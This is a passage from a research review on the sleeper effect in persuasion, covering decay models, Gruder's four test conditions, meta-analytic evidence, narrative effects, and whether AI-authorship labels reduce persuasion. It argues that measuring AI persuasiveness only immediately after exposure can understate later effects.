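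An evaluator who tested people only on day 0 and day 180 would find effects of 1.0 and 1.25 points and miss that the effect had been nearly six times as large in between. The AI's effect would seem negligible and fairly stable. One experiment by Pratkanis and colleagues showed a curve of this general shape within a single session, rising at the shorter delays and falling at the longer ones. A rise and fall might also help explain why Kumkale and Albarracín found no significant relationship between the length of the delay and the size of the sleeper effect. They suggest another reason, that longer delays weaken memory of the arguments as much as memory of the source.

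The size of the rise depends heavily on the difference between the two half-lives. If the warning's half-life were 40 days instead of 10, the effect would peak at only 1.8 points, on about day 52. Few studies could distinguish that peak from the initial 1.0 points.

One measure of an immediate post-test's error is its bias, the immediate effect minus the later effect, or E(0) − E(t). The bias is positive when the immediate test overstates the later effect and negative when it understates it. The table shows the bias in brackets for warnings of different strengths, with the same argument and half-lives.

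| Initial strength of the warning | Day 0 | Day 7 | Day 29 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (C = 0) | 10.0 | 9.2 (+0.8) | 7.2 (+2.8) | 1.25 (+8.75) |
| Moderate (C = 5) | 5.0 | 6.1 (−1.1) | 6.5 (−1.5) | 1.25 (+3.75) |
| Strong (C = 9) | 1.0 | 3.7 (−2.7) | 5.9 (−4.9) | 1.25 (−0.25) |

Without a warning, the immediate test overstates the effect at every later date. With a moderate warning, it understates the effect for about eight weeks and overstates it after that. With a strong warning, it understates the effect until about day 199, when the effect drops below its starting value of 1.0.

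The table also shows how an immediate test can make a warning look more effective than it is. On day 0, the strong warning removes 90% of the argument's effect. On day 29, it removes about 17%, and by day 180 people who saw the warning are no better protected than those who did not. A company that tested its warnings only on the day of the conversation could therefore miss that most of the protection fades within a month.

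### Is an immediate score a safe upper bound?

A sceptical evaluator could accept all of this and still defend the immediate test. Persuasion usually fades, as most follow-ups of AI persuasion have also found, so the immediate score should be the highest an AI will ever get. If that score is acceptably low, a delayed post-test would only confirm that the system is less persuasive than it first appeared.

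This reasoning is sound under ordinary decay. In the model, the immediate score is an upper bound whenever bC is no greater than aM, which includes every case without a discounting cue. The older experiments are consistent with this. Kumkale and Albarracín found that persuasion fell over time by an average d of about 0.23 among people who received an acceptance cue and about 0.11 among those who received only the message, although the evidence for the smaller decline was borderline.

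The argument fails when a strong cue is active during the first test and fades faster than the message. Suppose a company sets a limit of 5 points on the average effect. In the example with the strong warning, the AI scores 1.0 on day 0 and passes. It would also pass on day 180. But its effect is above the limit from about day 14 to day 57, so the immediate score would be falsely reassuring if people vote or invest their savings during those six weeks.

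In the example, any warning that initially removes more than a sixth of the argument's effect makes the later peak exceed the immediate score. If the warning removes 3 of the 10 points, the immediate effect is 7.0 and the peak is 7.4, and an evaluator could reasonably ignore the 0.4-point difference. The error becomes serious when the warning initially removes most of the argument's effect, because the immediate score is then low and looks most reassuring.

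An evaluator cannot tell from a low immediate score alone whether an argument is weak or a warning is temporarily suppressing a strong one. A 1-point argument with no warning produces the same immediate result as a 10-point argument with a warning that subtracts 9 points. If the effects of both arguments have a half-life of 60 days and the warning's effect has a half-life of about 10 days, then after 29 days the first message will have an effect of about 0.7 points and the second about 5.9.

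The evaluator can tell them apart on the first day by adding a message-only group, whose members hear the argument without any warning. Their immediate score estimates M, and in the model the effect on people who saw the warning can never exceed M. This restores a usable upper bound without a follow-up, but the bound is loose. In the example it is 10 points, while the actual peak is 5.9. The bound could still be too low if the warning led people to think harder about the arguments and find them more convincing. Kumkale and Albarracín suggest that people may think harder when a distrusted source turns out to have good arguments.

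## The four conditions for a strong test of the sleeper effect

A message-only group sets an upper bound on a later effect. Without one, researchers who find no sleeper effect also cannot tell whether the effect is absent or their experiment had no chance of producing it. Psychologists worked out what a fair test requires in the 1970s, after several searches for the effect had failed.

### The failed searches

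Gillig and Greenwald originally planned to use the sleeper effect to study how long people go on rejecting a message. About three-quarters of the recent survey textbooks on their shelves presented the effect as established. When Gillig and Greenwald could not produce it, finding it became their main aim.

Their seven experiments yielded usable data from 656 people. The messages argued against the widespread use of penicillin, against routine annual check-ups, or for massive doses of vitamin C. Gillig and Greenwald chose these topics because they expected few people to have counterarguments ready. In the first two experiments, the discounting cue was the source, a "nature therapist" who opposed drugs and modern medical techniques. In the other five, participants learned that the content was not necessarily factual. They rated their agreement on 15-point scales within a day of the message and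 again 10 to 14 days later.

Average agreement with the distrusted messages hardly changed. The pooled test used about 270 of the participants and had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point, so a small sample does not obviously explain the result. Three of the experiments also included a trusted source. Among people who had not heard counterarguments beforehand, agreement with the trusted source fell while agreement with the distrusted one held steady, which is a relative sleeper effect. Gillig and Greenwald concluded that an absolute sleeper effect could not be robust, and wrote that if one existed, they did not know where to find it.

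Capon and Hulbert (1973), in *The Sleeper Effect*, had reached a similar view from the published studies. They found that the effect might appear only under restrictive conditions, in subgroups defined by personality. According to Kumkale and Albarracín, Capon and Hulbert considered the effect so unreliable that they advised researchers to accept the null hypothesis that it does not exist rather than keep studying it.

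That advice goes further than the evidence. According to *The error of accepting the "theoretical" null hypothesis*, psychologists often confuse the specific prediction they tested with the broader theory behind it. Gillig and Greenwald had good evidence that their procedure did not produce a sleeper effect, but it is less clear that it could have produced one. Only one of their seven experiments had a message-only group, so in the other six they could not check how persuasive the message was without a cue.

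### What the test requires

The psychologist Thomas Cook had circulated an unpublished review of 13 experiments in 1971 and found little evidence for an absolute sleeper effect. Greenwald and colleagues trace the requirements for a strong test to that review. Gruder and colleagues (1978), in *Empirical tests of the absolute sleeper effect*, set them out as four conditions and tested them. Cook and his co-workers returned to the subject in 1979, in a review that warned against accepting the null hypothesis too readily. The conditions, with short names added here, are:

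1. Impact: the message by itself substantially changes attitudes at first.
2. Suppression: the discounting cue cancels that change at first.
3. Separation: the cue and the message come apart over time.
4. Residue: they come apart soon enough that the message by itself still has some influence.

| Condition | How to check it | What a null result means if the condition fails | What an immediate-only evaluation lacks |
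|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Compare the message-only group with the no-message control right after exposure | The message was too weak to have any influence to regain | A message-only group, if everyone sees the warning |
| Suppression | Compare the cue group with both of those groups right after exposure | The cue left most of the persuasion in place, so there was little room for a rise | A cue group, if nobody sees a warning |
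| Separation | Test the cue group's memory of the cue at the follow-up | The cue may still have been working, and a later test might find a rise | A follow-up of the cue group |
| Residue | Compare the message-only group's delayed opinion with the cue group's immediate opinion | The message had faded too, and an earlier test might have found a rise | A follow-up of the message-only group |

An evaluation that ends after one session can therefore check impact and suppression if it randomly assigns people to all three groups, but it cannot check separation or residue, no matter how many people take part.

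### How much the cue must suppress

The original wording of the suppression condition, as quoted by Pratkanis and colleagues, requires that the message's initial effect be "totally inhibited". Later summaries often require only a cue strong enough to suppress the initial change.

In the two-curve model, a sleeper effect can occur without total suppression. In the earlier example, if the warning removes 5 of the argument's 10 points, the persuasive effect rises from 5.0 to a peak of about 6.7. If it removes all 10, the persuasive effect rises from 0 to about 5.8. Total suppression makes the rise more than three times as large, so a study could detect it with roughly a twelfth of the participants. A study that meets the strict condition is therefore likely to find a sleeper effect if one exists, but a study that doesn't meet it may still find one.

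Later summaries also loosen the separation condition. The original requires that participants stop associating the cue with the message, while the looser version requires only that enough time passes between the two measurements. Any six-week follow-up might seem to meet the looser version, even if every participant still thinks of the warning whenever the topic comes up.

Impact and suppression are hard to achieve together, because a message strong enough to persuade people may also overpower the cue. When Pratkanis and colleagues asked participants to write down the best argument in each message, the messages became more persuasive, but it no longer mattered whether the source was trustworthy. Longer messages caused the same problem. Strong suppression returned only after the researchers added four screens of instructions, with examples of letters from unreliable sources.

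The four conditions describe what a test must achieve but leave open the choice of message, cue and delay, so they don't show how to solve such problems. This may be why, six years after Gruder's paper, Hannah and Sternthal (1984) could still write in *Detecting and Explaining the Sleeper Effect* that nobody had specified the conditions necessary for observing the effect.

### The residual-impact check

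The check on residue uses a group that saw the message without the cue. If a cue such as a warning loses all its influence, the people who saw it should end up with about the same opinion as this message-only group. The message-only group's delayed opinion therefore shows roughly how far the cue group's opinion could rise.

Gruder and colleagues proposed comparing the message-only group's delayed opinion with the cue group's immediate opinion. They called this comparison the sleeper effect ratio, although it is a significance test of the difference between the two. If the message-only group's delayed opinion is clearly higher, the cue group's opinion has room to rise. But if the two are about equal, the message has faded so much that even complete loss of the cue would produce no visible increase.

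In the earlier example with the strong warning, the cue group has room to rise by 6.2 points after 29 days (7.2 − 1.0), but by only 0.25 after 180 days (1.25 − 1.0). An evaluator who found no rise after a month would learn something about the warning, but one who found no rise after six months would learn almost nothing, because the argument's effect would have nearly worn off by then.

When Pratkanis and colleagues repeated Gruder's second experiment, opinion in the message-only group fell significantly over six weeks, and the check found no significant room for a rise (p > 0.2). Taken literally, this result meant that a sleeper effect should not have occurred, but they found one. They pointed out that their estimate of the message-only group's delayed opinion was imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, extended up to 10.6 on a scale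 from −60 to +60, and a true value that high would have left plenty of room for a rise.

This reply is fair, because a non-significant difference does not prove that no residue remained. But researchers would have to apply the same reasoning when they find no sleeper effect. A failed check would then often be inconclusive, and only a precise estimate close to the cue group's starting point would show that the message had faded too far.

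### Gruder's two experiments

Gruder and colleagues tested 161 undergraduates in their first experiment and measured their attitudes again after five weeks. In the second experiment, they tested 493 and measured attitudes again after six weeks. Participants underlined the important arguments as they read the message. A discounting cue followed the message, and participants rated the source's trustworthiness before giving their own opinion.

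The second experiment used a message against the four-day working week and compared five cues. Some were notes stating that the message's conclusion was false. Others relied on reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be limiting their freedom to decide. The version that Pratkanis and colleagues reused included the claim that "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe" the argument.

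Kumkale and Albarracín later calculated effect sizes for each cue. In the table, the initial effect is the difference from the baseline right after the message, and the later change is the difference between the two measurements. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Cue | Initial effect (d) | Later change (d) | Remembered the cue later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note calling the conclusion false | 0.40 (0.03 to 0.77) | 0.05 (−0.22 to 0.33) | 6% |
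| Reactance phrases | 0.34 (−0.02 to 0.70) | 0.17 (−0.10 to 0.44) | 3% |
| Note restating the conclusion and calling it wrong | 0.15 (−0.22 to 0.51) | 0.23 (−0.06 to 0.51) | 3% |
| Reactance phrases plus the restating note | −0.02 (−0.38 to 0.34) | 0.39 (0.10 to 0.67) | 3% |
| Reactance phrases plus the note that did not restate it | 0.07 (−0.31 to 0.44) | 0.44 (0.07 to 0.82) | 0.5% |

When a cue allowed less persuasion at first, opinion tended to rise more later. The two figures in each row add up to between 0.37 and 0.51, so if the baseline did not change, all five groups finished at a similar level. This would be expected if every cue had lost its influence and only the message, which was the same for all groups, still had an effect. Few people remembered any of the cues, including the one that produced almost no rise. The groups therefore differed mainly in how much the cue had reduced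 persuasion at first.

Gruder and colleagues report that three of the five cues met all the requirements, and that an absolute sleeper effect appeared only with those three. These are presumably the cues in the last three rows. For the restating note on its own, the interval for the later change includes zero. However, their significance test also accounted for how the no-message control changed over the six weeks, so the two results may differ.

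The first experiment showed a similar contrast between two messages. With the four-day week message, the initial effect was −0.01 and opinion later rose by 0.44. The other message argued against a new law that let drivers turn right at a red light. Its initial effect was 0.33 despite the disclaimer, and opinion then did not change (0.00). Only the four-day week message met the requirements, and the 0.33 suggests that the disclaimer did not suppress the traffic-light message enough. A disclaimer that works on one topic may therefore fail on another, so an evaluator would need to check suppression separately for each.

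These results call for caution because all the sleeper effects came from a single message, which Pratkanis and colleagues acknowledge may have been unusually well suited to producing one. The pattern across the five cues may also be partly a statistical artefact, because the immediate rating is used to calculate both columns. If a group happens to score low on the first day, its initial effect looks small and its later rise looks large, even if the cue made no difference. The wide, overlapping intervals are consistent with this explanation.

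Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The two cues that combined a note with reactance phrases had the smallest initial effects and the largest later rises, and a researcher could have predicted that they would be the strongest cues. An evaluator can avoid the artefact by choosing the cue in a pilot study and measuring the rise in new participants.

### Can any result count against the hypothesis?

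A researcher can use the four conditions to explain away almost any failure to find the sleeper effect, by saying that the message or the cue was too weak, or that the follow-up came too early or too late. If only successes count as strong tests, no experiment could refute the effect.

When a prediction fails, a researcher can report the failure or assume the theory is still right and revise the procedure. Greenwald and colleagues call this choice the disconfirmation dilemma. A researcher who always revises until the predicted result appears is confirming the theory rather than testing it. The final report may also omit the versions that failed, which makes the effect look more general than it is.

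The objection also has a logical side. If all four conditions hold, the cue group starts level with the baseline, the cue then stops holding the message back, and the message still has some influence, so a rise in persuasion follows almost by definition. Experiments can still test whether real messages and warnings ever meet all the conditions at once, and in particular whether a warning fades before the argument does.

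Researchers can check most of the conditions without looking at the cue group's delayed opinion, which is the result they are trying to predict. They can establish impact and suppression on the first day, and check residual impact by comparing the message-only group's delayed opinion with the cue group's immediate opinion. They could decide from these figures alone whether the study was a fair test, and only then look at whether the cue group's opinion had changed. A null result in a study that passed these checks would count against the hypothesis.

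The history partly supports this reply, because Cook's analysis dates from 1971, before Gruder's results, so nobody devised the conditions to explain them. Across the two experiments, a sleeper effect appeared in all four cases that met the conditions and in none of the three that did not. The shared immediate rating makes this pattern somewhat less impressive than it looks, but the three failures had a cause that was visible on the first day.

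Separation is the weak point in the defence. The most direct check is whether the cue group has caught up with the message-only group, but this relies on the same opinion the researcher is trying to predict. A memory test avoids that circularity but is less direct, because under the dissociation hypothesis, good memory of the warning does not show that separation failed.

Poor memory of the warning is more informative. Suppose hardly anyone in the cue group can recall or recognise the warning after six weeks, the message-only group is still clearly persuaded, and the cue group has not moved from the baseline. That would be strong evidence against the forgetting and dissociation explanations, since people can't easily apply a warning they don't remember. Differential decay would be harder to refute, because researchers have no measure of a cue's influence apart from the opinion itself.

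Greenwald and colleagues also doubted that the four conditions were complete, because some studies seemed to meet them and still found no sleeper effect, including Gillig and Greenwald's seven experiments and the first four by Pratkanis's group. This led them to notice that Gruder's cue had come after the message, whereas most earlier studies had put it first.

Gillig and Greenwald's experiments lacked message-only groups, so it is hard to know whether they met the conditions. The later comparison of cue order has a similar problem. When Pratkanis and colleagues moved Gruder's cue to before the message, opinion did not rise over six weeks, but the message had also been moderately persuasive from the start. Suppression was therefore incomplete in that group, and the experiment cannot show whether order itself matters or only matters because a cue that comes first suppresses less.

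## How strong the evidence for the sleeper effect is

Gruder's experiments showed that an absolute sleeper effect can occur, but every instance involved the same message, about the four-day working week. Later studies with other messages point to a small effect that appears mainly when the discounting cue comes after the message. They give little support to the idea that the effect grows with longer delays.

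### Sixteen computerised experiments

Pratkanis and colleagues suspected that the sleeper effect was real but too small for earlier studies to detect. They had 478 people read a series of short messages on a screen in one session. Some messages praised fictitious brands and named either the manufacturer or the magazine *Consumer Reports* as the source. Others took a side on a policy, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a US state. Participants gave their opinion of each brand or policy either straight away or after several other screens. Because each person gave many opinions, the design could detect smaller effects than one with a single opinion per person.

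The 16 experiments included 26 tests for a sleeper effect:

| | Cue after the message | Cue before or alongside the message |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 13 | 13 |
| Significant sleeper effects | 4 | 1 |
| Average d | +0.065 | −0.016 |

These d values come from the slope of opinion over time. The average was significantly above zero when the cue came last, but it was a third of 0.20, the benchmark for a small effect under Cohen's convention.

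Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 26 tests, so five is more than expected. However, Experiments 7, 8 and 10 each produced a significant rise that did not recur in a later experiment designed to repeat it. The result in Experiment 14 was borderline until the researchers removed three unpersuasive messages.

The failed replications are weaker evidence against the sleeper effect than they seem. The researchers calculated that those tests had only a 39% to 59% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.20, and a smaller effect would usually have gone undetected. The average effect across all the tests is therefore more informative than the number of tests that detected it.

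Experiment 16 produced the rise and fall that differential decay predicts, although a straight line fitted to the results across all the delays was flat. The researchers routinely tested for curves and found no other curve.

In Experiments 14 and 16, participants rated the source's trustworthiness just before giving their opinion, and at first they unexpectedly resisted even messages from trusted sources. Agreement with those messages then tended to rise too. Pratkanis and colleagues suggest that the rating task drew attention to the attempt at persuasion and made people wary. If so, asking about trust just before an immediate post-test could lower the score.

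### The six-week replication

For Experiment 17, Pratkanis and colleagues returned to paper booklets and repeated Gruder's second experiment, adding a group that saw the discounting cue first. Six weeks later, they telephoned the 400 students for a "University Interest Survey" and reached 294. The students they reached had given about the same immediate opinions as those they missed, so there was no sign that attrition had distorted the comparison.

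Kumkale and Albarracín later calculated how much each group's agreement changed over the six weeks:

| Message and cue | Change (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-word message, cue after | 0.30 | 0.00 to 0.59 |
| 300-word version, cue after | 0.23 | −0.05 to 0.50 |
| 1,000-word message, cue before | −0.08 | −0.35 to 0.19 |

The rise relative to the no-message control was significant for the full message and borderline for the short version. Few students could recall the cue by then. The rise occurred even though the residual-impact check failed.

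This is some of the best evidence for an absolute sleeper effect. A second research team found the effect after six weeks, with a proper baseline and a follow-up that participants had no reason to connect with the original session. The replication makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke, but it used Gruder's message and strongest cue, so it doesn't show that other messages would have the same effect. Pratkanis and colleagues acknowledge that a wider range of topics might have produced only a weak effect.

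### The average across 72 data sets

Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports, all of which measured persuasion at least twice after the message. In their results, a positive d means that agreement rose between the two measurements:

| Condition | Change (d) | 95% confidence interval | Data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance cue | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 | 47 |
| Discounting cue | +0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 72 |
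| No message | +0.08 | −0.02 to 0.20 | 13 |

Agreement rose slightly among people who received a discounting cue, but it rose just as much among people who received no message. On average, then, the studies show a relative sleeper effect, not an absolute one.

The baseline is the weak point in this conclusion. It comes from only 13 data sets, and its interval runs from a slight fall to a rise of 0.20. If opinion in the control groups was stable, the average would be a very small absolute sleeper effect.

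An appendix to the meta-analysis compares the groups with one another at each measurement, which gives a slightly different picture:

| Comparison with the no-message control | Right after (d) | Later (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Message only | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Message and acceptance cue | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Message and discounting cue | 0.19 | 0.30 |

At the later measurement, all three groups were about equally far above the baseline. The discounting-cue group's gap had widened from 0.19 to 0.30, as it would in an absolute sleeper effect, but the confidence intervals overlap and the two figures come from partly different sets of studies.

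The evidence that a discounting cue's effect fades is much clearer than the evidence that persuasion rises. Compared with the message alone, a cue lowered agreement by 0.31 right after exposure but by only 0.02 later. The effect of real cues therefore faded, as the warning's did in the worked example.

### Where the effect is largest

The average combines studies that could be expected to show a sleeper effect with many that could not. In more than half of the data sets, the cue came before the message, and in those opinion hardly changed. The rise was largest, at about 0.25, when the cue came after the message and participants were better able or more motivated to think about the message. Kumkale and Albarracín inferred ability and motivation from whether participants went through the message more than once, whether the topic affected their immediate goals, and how much they already knew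 about it.

This rise was significantly larger than the rise in the control groups, so it qualifies as an absolute sleeper effect. Subtracting the baseline change of 0.08 leaves about 0.17, which is still small.

The estimate also depends heavily on Gruder's materials. The meta-analysis's table of studies lists ten data sets in which the cue came last and the topic was personally relevant. Nine of them came from Gruder's experiments or the six-week replication, and eight used the message about the four-day week. Kumkale and Albarracín checked that their conclusions held without the experiments by Pratkanis's group, but that check still included Gruder's own data. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 0.25 is due to favourable conditions in general and how much to one unusually suitable message.

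Two studies with other materials suggest that careful thought does matter. Mazursky and Schul (1988) showed people an advertisement for a new type of car, followed by a disclaimer. Agreement rose by 0.59 among those told to imagine driving the car and write down their thoughts about the arguments, and fell by 0.26 among those not told to do so. Priester and colleagues (1999) found a rise of 0.61 among people who enjoy thinking hard and a fall of 0.17 among people who don't. The samples were small, and the interval for the 0.61 rise runs from −0.11 to 1.34.

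The sleeper effect can also occur when the cue comes before the message. Hannah and Sternthal put the cue first in their 1984 experiments and still found rises of 0.82 and 1.13 in two groups. Kumkale and Albarracín point out that these participants answered several questions about both the message and the cue, which ensured close attention to each. The meta-analysis treated the larger figure as an outlier.

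The kind of cue seemed to matter too. Agreement rose by 0.22 when the cue was a disclaimer about the message but by only 0.02 when it was an untrustworthy source. Part of this difference is due to order, because the disclaimers always came after the message and most of the sources came before it. When the source came after the message, agreement rose by 0.09. This was still less than the rise with disclaimers, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

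### Why a low first score may predict a rise

Across 26 data sets, Kumkale and Albarracín found that persuasion rose more over time where the initial effect had been smaller, as the suppression condition predicts. When the initial effect was 0.10 lower, the later rise was on average about 0.05 larger.

The relationship may also be partly a statistical artefact, as with Gruder's five cues, because both figures depend on the same immediate rating. Kumkale and Albarracín themselves call it "perhaps a statistical necessity".

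By a rough calculation, chance could account for more than half of the observed slope of −0.48 (standard error 0.16). If every study had the same true effects, the cue and control groups were the same size, and people's immediate and delayed ratings had a correlation of 0.42, the average in the meta-analysis, random error alone would produce a slope of −(1 − 0.42) / 2, or −0.29. The remaining 0.19 is only slightly larger than the standard error. The initial effects also varied no more across the studies than expected from random sampling.

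This problem weakens the evidence that strong suppression causes a larger rise, but it does not undermine the average rise of 0.25, because the meta-analysis did not select studies for their low initial scores. If an evaluator retests only the AI systems with surprisingly low immediate scores, some of those scores will rise simply because they were low by chance the first time.

### Whether longer delays produce larger effects

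Kumkale and Albarracín found no significant tendency for studies with longer delays to report larger rises in persuasion. Longer delays should produce larger rises if the sleeper effect is persuasion that builds up over time, as people often understand it.

This result counts against a strong claim that persuasion depends on timing, and the meta-analysis gives no basis for predicting that an effect will be larger after six weeks than after one. Persuasion can still differ between an immediate and a delayed test, as it did when the cue came last and participants thought carefully about the message, so evaluators have a reason to measure again later.

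One possible reason is that the length of the delay matters less than what happens during it. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, note that sleeper effects have appeared after an hour as well as after a week. Someone who spends an hour reading dozens of other messages might lose track of a message's source as thoroughly as someone who spends a quiet week thinking about other things.

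Still, the studies were poorly suited to detecting an effect of delay. The average interval before the first delayed test was only 18 days, and in about a fifth of the data sets all the measurements took place in one session. The null result therefore provides little information about follow-ups after three or six months.

Only about a tenth of the data sets had more than two measurements, so the analysis mostly compared short delays in some studies with long delays in others, and those studies also differed in their messages, cues and participants. If the effect rose and then fell, there could be no overall trend. The analysis also included the many studies in which the cue came before the message, where there was little sleeper effect to vary with time.

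The discounting-cue groups were also small, and half had 27 people or fewer. With the same correlation of 0.42 between ratings, a test on 27 people would detect a true rise of 0.25 only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 150 people, and more if the researchers also had to subtract the change in a control group.

Two studies in the meta-analysis varied the delay directly. Hennigan and colleagues (1982) tested people after two, five or nine weeks. Among readers who expected to pass the message on, the changes were 0.11, 0.13 and 0.23. Among those who expected to receive more information, they were 0.03, −0.31 and 0.04. All six confidence intervals included zero. Weber (1972) compared delays of three and seven weeks. When the message named its source 22 times, agreement fell by 0.10 after three weeks and by 0.76 after seven. When it named the source only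 twice, agreement barely changed at either delay.

Neither study found steady growth in both of its conditions. But both presented the cue before the message, so their results can't show how the delay matters when a sleeper effect is most likely. There is so little evidence on delay that a real influence could have been missed.

### When a trusted source makes weak arguments

Researchers studying the sleeper effect long assumed that people forget the source before the arguments. Albarracín and colleagues proposed that people better remember whichever of the two they focused on. Persuasion could also rise if people focus on a trustworthy source and later forget that its arguments were poor.

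In the first of three experiments, 215 students read two advertisements for a fictitious party in a student election, one describing the party's plans and the other its candidates. Some students saw strong arguments but candidates with little relevant experience. Others saw weak arguments, such as a plan to spend unused tuition fees on student government banquets, but impressive candidates. The students gave their opinion, then answered questions about either the arguments or the candidates, and gave their opinion again about 45 minutes later.

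The second experiment had 74 students in the equivalent groups and directed their attention as they read. The table shows how average opinion changed on a scale from −5 to +5.

| Advertisements | Focus of attention | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, less credible candidates | Arguments | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Strong arguments, less credible candidates | Candidates | −0.53 | +0.04 |
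| Weak arguments, credible candidates | Candidates | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| Weak arguments, credible candidates | Arguments | −0.26 | −0.46 |

In both experiments, support for the party rose when students had focused on its stronger feature. The first row shows the traditional sleeper effect, and the third shows the new one. Neither experiment had a no-message control, but general drift is unlikely to explain the changes because opinion moved in different directions. In the second experiment, average opinion also stayed the same when the arguments and the candidates were both strong or both weak.

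Students in the second experiment remembered more about whatever they had focused on, and this difference in memory helped explain the changes in opinion. The direction of cause is less certain, because an analysis that treated the change in opinion as the cause of the biased memory also fitted the data.

The third experiment used a longer delay and included a no-message control. Students in Turkey read weak arguments for joining the European Union, attributed to a professor working on EU affairs. Among the 40 students who first rated the professor's expertise and trustworthiness, support for membership rose by 0.44 points over seven days. It hardly changed among those who read the same message without rating him (+0.02) or read no message (−0.09).

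The changes are small for an 11-point scale, and the longest delay was only a week. The weak arguments also may not have fully suppressed the professor's influence at the start. Students who rated him began at 2.42, compared with 1.67 for the control group, although that difference was not significant.

The 2017 findings nevertheless widen the range of cases in which an immediate post-test might underestimate later persuasion. Most accounts of the sleeper effect concern strong arguments from a distrusted source. If the findings hold more generally, a trusted AI system that makes weak arguments could also gain influence later, once people remember that they trusted it but forget why its arguments failed to convince them.

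Albarracín and colleagues also reanalyzed the data from the 2004 meta-analysis. Agreement with distrusted sources rose by 0.13 when the study described the source briefly, but did not change (0.00) when the description was long. This fits the idea that a detailed description makes the source easier to remember, though the studies may have differed in other ways.

### Delayed effects of stories

Fiction might contain its own discounting cue, because readers know that an author can make things up. In earlier experiments on fiction, characters in a story exchanged false claims, such as that brushing is bad for your teeth. Readers may doubt such a claim at first, then later remember it but forget that it came from a story.

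Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested for the sleeper effect with 81 people. Some read a story that contained both true and false statements about the real world, and others read a control story. The false statements had a large effect on beliefs right after reading, and a larger one in a separate group tested two weeks later. Readers tested right away were less certain of their beliefs than the control group, but those tested two weeks later were about as certain. Appel and Richter interpret this as a sign that readers had absorbed the false information into their general knowledge.

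The control story gives the result a baseline. But if the participants were evenly divided by story and by time of testing, each group had only about 20 people, so chance differences between groups could easily affect the size of the increase. The large immediate effect also means that knowing the story was fiction had not fully suppressed its influence. The later growth may have another cause, such as readers continuing to think about the characters and events.

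Later research has confirmed that stories can persuade, but it offers less support for the idea that their effect grows over time. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, found that exposure to a story correlated with matching beliefs at 0.17 and with matching attitudes at 0.19 (d of roughly 0.35 and 0.39). Appel and Mara (2013) describe the influence of fiction as "quite durable", citing studies in which it remained strong after two weeks, which is compatible with a sleeper effect but could also happen without one.

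Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 studies that compared stories with non-narrative messages such as brochures, both immediately and after a delay. Stories had a stronger effect on attitudes and intentions at both times, and on behaviour after the delay. They found no such difference for beliefs, the outcome measured in the 2007 experiment.

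This comparison shows that stories keep their advantage, but not that their influence increases. Suppose a story moves opinion by 10 points and a brochure by 6, and these effects later shrink to 8 and 2. The story's advantage has grown from 4 points to 6, even though both have become less persuasive. Testing for an absolute sleeper effect would require a group that received no relevant message.

### A recent attempt

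Large preregistered replications, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, are hard to find. In a smaller test for the master's thesis *Reviving the Sleeper Effect*, Riffat (2024) recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Riffat varied the credibility of the discounting cue, whether the cue came before or after the message, and whether participants read the message once or twice. Participants reported their attitudes before the message, after it, and a week later.

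Riffat found no change in attitudes over time but attributes this to the standardisation of the attitude measure. If researchers rescale the scores separately at each measurement so that the average is always zero, the overall average stays the same even if participants' attitudes change. The experiment also had about 25 people in each of its eight combinations of conditions, which is about the same as the typical group in the 2004 meta-analysis and too few to detect an effect of 0.25 reliably.

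## Whether AI labels, warnings and disclosures act as discounting cues

In the older experiments, persuasion rose later mainly when a cue had held it back at first. An AI system could produce the same pattern only if something people learn about it, such as a label or a warning, makes it less persuasive at first. Labels that only identify the author as an AI have almost no such effect. Persuasion measured the same day does fall when people learn that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion, hear that it is biased against their party, or read a correction of what it wrote. The studies that found these reductions did not measure how long they lasted.

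### Labels that identify the author as an AI

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

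The arguments moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points, and the label made no detectable difference. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Disbelief in the label doesn't explain this, because 94.6% of the people who saw it believed that an AI was the author.

At the lowest end of that interval, the label would remove 1.7 of the 9.7 points, or about 18%. With the half-lives from the earlier worked example, persuasion would peak after about a day at almost the same level as at the start, so even then there would be no noticeable sleeper effect. However, the label described the AI as an expert, which may have raised trust as much as the mention of AI lowered it.

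Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a plainer label and put it after the message, where a sleeper effect is most likely. They showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. About half saw an AI icon at the end, with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale, but support for the policy differed by only a non-significant 0.02. Because everyone read an article about the policy and nobody rated the policy beforehand, the experiment can't show whether the article persuaded anyone, and so whether there was any persuasion for the label to suppress.

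In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested an AI label on chatbot conversations in late July 2026, days before the EU began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. They had 1,500 UK adults exchange two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure, while another saw the EU's "AI generated" badge on a card before the chat and a banner throughout it.

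Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 with it. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to disregard, ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants probably learned little from the label. In every group, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

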